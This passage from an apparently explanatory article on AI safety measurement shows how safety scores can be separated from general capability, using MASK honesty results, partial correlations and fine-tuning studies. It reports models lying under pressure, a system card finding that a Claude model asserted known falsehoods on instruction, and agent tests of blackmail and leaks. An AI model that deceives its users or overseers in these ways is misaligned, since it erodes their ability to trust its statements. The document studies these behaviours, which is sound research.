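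This is evidence against coherence simply rising with capability, but the measure is flawed because a sequence passes if the model's choices never change. A model that ignored every improvement could score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, and its choices changed unusually little from one version to the next. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect how often they responded to the changes.

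Another way to test whether preferences matter is to see whether they affect behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and the functions predicted 94% of new choices correctly. But according to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable improvement in the models' work when they used preferred outcomes as incentives. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing a model's deployment context changed its preferences between countries.

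Both findings count against a strong version of the theory, in which one stable set of values guides everything a model does. They don't rule out weaker versions, since a model could have preferences that affect its choices but not its effort.

### Do reasoning and truthfulness compete?

A second example shows that a panel of closely related models can be misleading. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on TruthfulQA with scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The correlation was −0.989 across eight sizes of the Pythia model, above 0.78 among larger models from several other families, and 0.72 across 34 leading models from ten developers. Amin concludes that reasoning and truthfulness trade off in models below a certain size and support each other above it.

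The Pythia correlation is weak evidence that reasoning affects truthfulness. If one score rises steadily with model size and the other falls steadily, their correlation will be close to −1 whether or not reasoning has any effect. The cost of running the models would also correlate strongly with truthfulness. Amin reports that randomly reshuffling the scores would produce such a strong correlation only about four times in 100,000. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out model size as the common cause.

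The change of sign shows that a directional prediction can be right for some models and wrong for others. A theory that better reasoning makes models less truthful would seem to succeed on Pythia and fail on the leading models. Amin's theory allows for both results, but the size at which the sign changes varies from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and some families show no change, so the theory is hard to refute with the direction of a correlation.

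Amin also divided both scores by the model's width, a measure of how much information each layer can carry. The Pythia correlation changed from −0.989 to 0.963. As Amin acknowledges, dividing two scores by the same growing number can create a positive correlation where none exists.

The study's most useful test is numerical. Amin fitted equations to the scores of some models and used them to predict the scores of Llama 2, with an average error of 5.6%, compared with 10.2% for the best simpler formula. This is closer to the kind of prediction Meehl wanted, because it could easily have failed. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the equations were fitted to Pythia's scores alone or also to those of the first Llama models. If they were fitted to both, predicting Llama 2 was easier.

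### How far does the comparison with psychology hold?

Meehl's central point carries over to language models, but the circumstances are different in several ways.

Panels of models are much smaller than most samples of people, but background correlations among models are so much larger that a small panel is still enough to detect them. To have a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09, the average in the management and psychology journals mentioned earlier, a study needs about 1,050 people. For Meehl's figure of 0.30, it needs about 92. For the 0.55 expected between ETHICS and sycophancy, 26 models are enough.

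Small panels still produce unstable results when the true correlation is weak. The apparent trade-off among seven models, for example, disappeared in a larger panel. In the agent study by Wang and colleagues, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.45 among the first 21 models but 0.54 among six newer ones. With six models, the true value could be from about −0.5 to 0.9. The direction of a result can therefore be almost certain for one pair of safety tests and close to chance for another.

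The causes of background correlations are also easier to identify in language models. The correlations Meehl described came from a mix of genes, upbringing and social class that nobody could fully measure. Among language models, one measurable factor, general capability, accounts for much of the pattern. This makes the direction of a correlation easier to guess, but it also lets researchers estimate the background correlation before they run a study, and lets readers check whether a successful prediction had a real chance of failing.

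Like general capability, developers' safety training can move two scores together, as it may with AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. When it does, the product rule underestimates the background correlation. For example, a theory that refusing harmful tasks makes a model better at protecting privacy could predict the right direction only because some developers train for both.

A psychologist can draw people at random from a large population, whereas a panel of language models may include most of the well-known models available at the time. Sampling error still matters for such a panel, because a theory about how safety works in language models should also apply to models that developers haven't built yet, and today's models are a small and unrepresentative sample of all the models it should cover.

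Finally, the background correlations are less universal than in Meehl's data, because scores on some safety tests barely correlate with capability. The same directional prediction can therefore be nearly uninformative on one benchmark and informative on another.

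## How can a safety property be separated from general capability?

Researchers have four main ways to check whether a safety score measures more than general capability. They can adjust for capability statistically, choose a metric that excludes it, test a model's beliefs separately from its statements, or change a single model and compare it with the version before the change.

### Adjusting for capability

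A partial correlation is the easiest method, because it needs only scores that researchers already have. If A and B are two safety tests and C is the capabilities score, the formula is:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

Each r is the correlation between the two measures in its label. The product r_AC × r_BC is the correlation that capability alone would produce, so the numerator is the observed correlation minus that amount. The denominator rescales the difference because adjusting for capability also removes some of the variation in both tests.

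In the 2024 survey, ETHICS and TruthfulQA had capabilities correlations of 0.82 and 0.81. Suppose they correlated with each other at 0.75.

1. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.82 × 0.81, or 0.664.
2. The excess is 0.75 − 0.664, or 0.086.
3. The bottom of the fraction is 0.336, so the partial correlation is 0.086/0.336, or about 0.26.

The link between the tests looked strong, but it is weak once capability is accounted for. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.59, so 26 models are too few to tell whether the tests have anything in common besides capability.

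### When the capabilities score contains errors

The formula treats the capabilities score as a perfect measure of capability. Real scores contain error, so the adjustment removes too little of capability's effect. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from true differences rather than error.

Suppose two tests correlate with true capability at 0.82 and 0.81 and have nothing else in common. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, should be zero. But if the capabilities score has a reliability of 0.8, its correlations with the tests are multiplied by √0.8 and fall to 0.73 and 0.72. The tests still correlate with each other at 0.66, while the adjustment subtracts only 0.53. The formula gives a partial correlation of 0.28, slightly higher than the 0.26 in the first example.

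*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings, which both rise on hot days. In 120 simulated days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33 that was still statistically significant. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, this false link was significant 92% of the time.

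A larger sample makes this worse because it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A false partial correlation of 0.28 would pass a directional test at the 5% level about 39% of the time with 26 models and about 89% of the time with 100. Meehl found the same paradox in directional tests.

Basing the capabilities score on more benchmarks helps. If benchmarks all measure the same thing and correlate at 0.675, the average in the survey, a score based on two of them has a reliability of about 0.81. A score based on twelve has a reliability of about 0.96, which would reduce the false partial correlation from 0.28 to 0.07. But adding benchmarks corrects only the errors that differ between them. If none of the twelve benchmarks measures tool use, the score won't reflect that skill, however reliable it is.

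Random error in the capability measure also matters much less when one of the safety tests barely correlates with capability. For example, Wang and colleagues found an adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. Their capability measure correlated at just 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, so random error in that measure can't explain the link.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the error in each measure along with the relationships between the properties. They reanalysed a survey in which 604 adults had completed two personality questionnaires that both measured extraversion. With ordinary adjustment, each extraversion score appeared to predict many kinds of behaviour independently of the other, as if the two scores measured different traits. When the analysis allowed for measurement error, the scores almost never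 predicted behaviour independently of each other.

Such models usually need large samples. Kearns, who combined one with the effect of model size, had 4,395 language models to work with. For smaller panels, a researcher can try several assumed reliabilities and see whether the conclusion changes. If R is the reliability of the capabilities score, the corrected formula is:

partial correlation = (R × r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((R − r_AC²)(R − r_BC²))

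The table applies it to the first example, in which the two tests correlate at 0.75.

| Assumed reliability | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | −0.14 |

The 0.26 link disappears if the capabilities score has a reliability of about 0.89, so anyone who reports it as evidence of a shared safety property would need to show that the score is more reliable than that.

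### When capability is a cause of safety

Adjusting for capability can also remove too much. Suppose researchers have a benchmark of accidents like the earlier example, where an agent deletes the wrong files because it misunderstood an instruction, and also know how often users lose files this way in practice. Both measures are scored so that higher is safer. If each correlates with capability at 0.80 and they correlate with each other at 0.64, their partial correlation controlling for capability is exactly zero, even though the benchmark predicts real file losses.

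The benchmark predicts real accidents fairly well, because models that understand instructions better have fewer accidents both in the test and in use. A researcher who adjusts for capability removes the part of the safety property that capability causes, and might then wrongly conclude that the benchmark can't predict real accidents.

The data can't show whether to adjust for capability. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that a confounder, which causes two other variables, can produce the same correlations as a mediator, which carries an effect from one variable to the other. The statistical test is also the same in both cases. If extra training data makes a model more capable and therefore less prone to accidents, capability is a mediator, and adjusting for it hides the benefit of the data. Researchers need to decide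 what causes what before they choose the adjustment.

### Metrics that leave accuracy out

Sometimes researchers can remove capability from the metric itself instead of estimating its influence afterwards. Calibration is the clearest case, because the Brier score can be split into a calibration term and a refinement term.

The split follows from a little algebra. Suppose a model states a confidence of c and is right a share p of the time. Each right answer adds (1 − c)² to the total and each wrong one adds c², so the average is:

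p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. Statisticians call the second term refinement. Because of refinement, two perfectly calibrated models that are right 90% and 60% of the time have different Brier scores, 0.09 and 0.24.

Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy correlated at 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with calibration error. The gap was wider among base models (0.986 and 0.025). It also appeared among image classifiers (0.985 and 0.152), so the problem isn't specific to language. Calibration error averaged 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models, which a researcher who looked only at Brier scores could easily miss.

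Calibration error has its own weakness, because a model can score well even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, two models might each answer 75% of questions correctly. One always gives 75% confidence. The other gives 100% on half the questions and gets them all right, and gives 50% on the rest and gets half of them right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only the second model's confidence helps users decide which answers to check. The second model has a better Brier score (0.125, compared with 0.188), so a metric that leaves out refinement to remove the effect of accuracy also loses some useful information.

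One compromise is to compare a model's Brier score with the score it would get by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. The first model in the example does not improve on that baseline, and the second improves on it by a third. This comparison no longer favours a model just for answering more questions correctly, although knowing which answers are right may itself be a capability.

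Researchers could instead keep the Brier score but use it only to compare methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt this rule would last. Early work on image corruption proposed robustness metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later work drifted towards metrics that correlated more closely with capability. Once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers face pressure to improve the score by any means, including by using a more capable model. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend metrics with the control built in.

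A safety property can be separated from general capability only when someone can write a formula for how capability affects the score. For most safety properties, nobody can do this. For example, no formula splits a model's answer to a harmful request into a part due to willingness and a part due to skill.

### Testing belief and statement separately

MASK, the honesty benchmark described earlier, separates honesty from knowledge by testing a model on the same fact in two ways. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps.

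1. The model responds to a pressure prompt, a realistic situation that gives it a reason to state something false. It might have to write a press statement for an organisation that would benefit from the falsehood. People wrote these prompts, and they avoided direct orders to lie and obviously fictional settings.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, it also answers two indirect questions. If its answers are inconsistent, the researchers record that it has no belief.
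3. Another language model, the judge, works out what each response implies about the proposition. Vague phrases such as "some people say" don't count as a clear answer.
4. A program compares the results. It compares the belief with the truth to measure accuracy, and the statement with the belief to measure honesty.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated process on 86.4% of them. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly been honest or clearly lied. This is useful support, but the pressure may not have disappeared completely, since the model could continue to play its assigned role.

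### Did honesty fall as models grew?

The fall in honesty with training compute across MASK's 27 models (−0.60) is hard to interpret, because evasive answers and missing beliefs both raise the honesty score. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, had both the lowest rate of lying (13% of examples) and the lowest rate of clear honesty (14%). In the remaining 73%, it avoided the question or had no consistent belief. Its honesty score was therefore 87%, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Claude stated its belief under pressure more than three times as often.

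Ren and colleagues checked this by leaving out the examples in which a model had no belief. The correlation between compute and honesty weakened but remained negative. When they also used a stricter score, which counts a model as lying if it lies even once in ten attempts at the same prompt, the correlation disappeared.

The published scores allow another check that also leaves out evasive answers. The last column of the table covers only the cases in which a Qwen 2.5 model clearly lied or clearly told the truth as it saw it, and gives the share in which it was honest.

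| Model | Accuracy (%) | Honest (%) | Lied (%) | Honest share of clear cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 21 | 16 | 15 | 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 29 | 26 | 27 | 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 47 | 31 | 34 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52 | 29 | 39 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64 | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 29 | 44 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66 | 23 | 49 | 32 |

In this family, larger models lied more even when they gave a clear answer, so missing beliefs don't explain the whole decline. But other families don't show the same trend. In both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 1.5, the honest share was 44% for the smallest and the largest model. There is fairly good evidence that size alone didn't make these models more honest, but much weaker evidence that it made them less honest.

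Later results suggest that training matters more than size. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives an honesty score of around 45% for its coding model and several comparable ones, but 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic report from April 2026, lists 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. These organisations ran their own tests and may have scored them differently, so small gaps between their figures mean little, though the gap between 45% and 88% is harder to dismiss.

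Honesty has not risen steadily since then either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model beat its predecessor on most capability tests but was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. A benchmark that combined honesty and knowledge in one score might not have detected this.

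MASK can still miss lies, because it checks only one proposition per example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that models often lied about something else in the same response, or deceived in another way. A second judge frequently found lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest. The paper considers this less serious for comparing models, since large differences should still be visible. That is reasonable if MASK misses about the same share of lies for every model. But if more capable models tend to deceive in subtler ways, MASK would miss a larger share of their lies, and capability would affect the honesty score.

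### Changing one model

A difference in scores between finished models could always have several causes, because even models from a single developer can differ in size, data and training methods. An experiment avoids most of this problem by changing one thing about a model and testing it before and after. Meehl excluded pure experiments from his argument for a similar reason.

Ren and colleagues tried two ways to make Llama 2 models more honest on MASK. The first added an instruction to be honest and truthful, which raised the score by 12.2 percentage points for the 7B model and 8.8 for the 13B model. The second trained small additions to the model that pushed its internal activity towards the pattern seen when it had been told to be honest, which raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. A different method worked better on each model, so we can't safely predict from either result what would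 happen with a third model.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports larger gains for Llama 3.3 70B. Three methods of adjusting the model's internal activity while it generated text raised its honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for facts the model had learned or been given in its context, and smaller for prompts that invited it to invent statistics. The model's size and training history were the same in every condition, so neither can explain the change.

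These experiments show that people can change a model's honesty without building a more capable model, but they don't prove that its capability stayed the same. An intervention can damage a model's abilities, and that damage can look like a change in safety.

### When lost capability looks like harm

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example of this. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a particular task, could weaken the model's safety training even when the new data were harmless. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks and gave them 1,840 questions from safety benchmarks. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, judged the responses.

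The table shows results for two of the models on three of the tasks. In GSM8K, the model has to write worked solutions to mathematics problems. In ARC, it has to give the letter of the right answer to a science question, and in BoolQ, it has to say whether a statement about a passage is true or false. For each task, the researchers chose the fine-tuned version with the highest accuracy.

| Model | Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Judged harmful before (%) | Judged harmful after (%) |
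|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 58 | 73 | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | ARC | 78 | 87 | 27.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | BoolQ | 87 | 90 | 27.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | 44 | 77 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | ARC | 86 | 91 | 6.8 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | BoolQ | 87 | 91 | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Both models appeared much more dangerous after training on ARC, but Llama Guard had labelled many harmless responses unsafe. When the researchers read some of the responses, they found that models trained on such restricted formats answered almost everything in the same way. Asked for something harmful, a model might reply with a single letter, which helps nobody do harm. Llama Guard probably mislabelled these replies because they were so unlike the responses it had learned to judge.

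Vishnubhotla and colleagues confirmed the pattern with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model. High perplexity is a sign of incoherent writing. Among the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 4B, those with higher perplexity also had higher harmfulness scores on average, because Llama Guard was scoring a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

The model had lost the ability to write a normal reply, which ARC doesn't test. Accuracy on the training task rose in every row of the table, so a researcher who used ARC accuracy to check that the model was still capable would have concluded that it had become more capable and less safe.

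The same damage could make a model look safer under a different scoring method. A test that checked only for harmful instructions would give full marks to a single-letter reply, much as AgentHarm gives credit for failed attempts. The sharp fall in Qwen3 4B's score after BoolQ training may be no more trustworthy than the rise after ARC, because BoolQ training also led to incoherent replies.

The measured benefit of a safety method can also be misleading. SafeLoRA limits how far fine-tuning can move a model away from its safety training. With it, the harmfulness score of the Qwen3 4B model trained on ARC was about 5% instead of 48.7%, and accuracy was only one or two percentage points lower. But SafeLoRA also reduced the loss of coherence on tasks like ARC, so some of the apparent gain in safety could come from the model keeping its ability to write sentences.

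The safety measurements also disagreed for reasons other than incoherence. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was less harmful than the original model on one set of safety questions and more harmful on another. A second judge, which checked only whether models complied with requests, sometimes showed the opposite trend to Llama Guard. Comparing a model before and after training removes differences between models, but the result is still unreliable if the measure of safety is bad.

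Vishnubhotla and colleagues advise researchers to report perplexity alongside safety scores, or to rewrite the safety questions in the format the model has learned. Researchers can also leave out broken models. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) omitted the result for one fine-tuned model that could hardly produce the format a deception benchmark required. This avoids a meaningless score, but if the most heavily altered models are the ones that break, the remaining results may understate the training's effect.

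### Convergent and discriminant validity

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more general standard in 1959. A test has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if it correlates less strongly with tests of different properties. To check both, a researcher measures at least two properties, each with at least two methods.

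Suppose a researcher tests honesty and knowledge, each with multiple-choice questions and with written answers. The correlations in the table are invented.

| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Honesty by both methods | 0.60 |
| Knowledge by both methods | 0.80 |
| Honesty and knowledge, both multiple-choice | 0.35 |
| Honesty and knowledge, both written | 0.30 |
| Honesty by one method, knowledge by the other | 0.10 to 0.15 |

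The honesty tests meet the standard because they correlate more strongly with each other than with either knowledge test. If they had correlated at only 0.20, a shared format would have mattered more than shared honesty. This is a risk for language models. Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format often predicted correlations between benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

General capability alone could not produce the pattern in the table. If it were the only link between the tests, each correlation would be the product of two capabilities correlations. The product of the first two rows would then equal the product of the next two, because both would contain the same four capabilities correlations. In the table, these products are 0.48 and 0.105. The two same-property correlations can both be larger than the other two only if the tests share something besides capability.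 The prediction therefore concerns the relative size of several correlations, which brings it closer to the numerical predictions that Meehl wanted. In a small panel, all of these correlations would have wide margins of error.

Wang and colleagues used Campbell and Fiske's ideas to decide which of their agent tests should agree. They took the link between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks as convergent evidence, and compared AgentHarm with success on retail tasks as a discriminant check. The plausible range for AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with task success was −0.79 to 0.23, so it is uncertain whether AgentHarm is distinct from skill at ordinary tasks.

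MASK has good evidence of discriminant validity, because honesty and accuracy moved in different directions with compute even though the same judge scored both on the same examples. It has less evidence of convergent validity. Ren and colleagues measured how much models preferred honest actions, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less on MASK, with a correlation of −51.9% when examples without a belief were included. But the comparison didn't adjust for capability, and stated preferences may not match behaviour.

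*Lies We Can See* (2026) compared MASK scores with how often 12 models won a social deduction game as the impostor, a role that requires deceiving the other players. The researchers expected more honest models to win less often, but found no significant correlation. With 12 models, only a correlation of about −0.5 or stronger would have been significant. The game also measures the capability to deceive when a role demands it, whereas MASK measures how readily a model lies. A better convergent test would record how often models deceive someone during ordinary work, when they could be honest instead.
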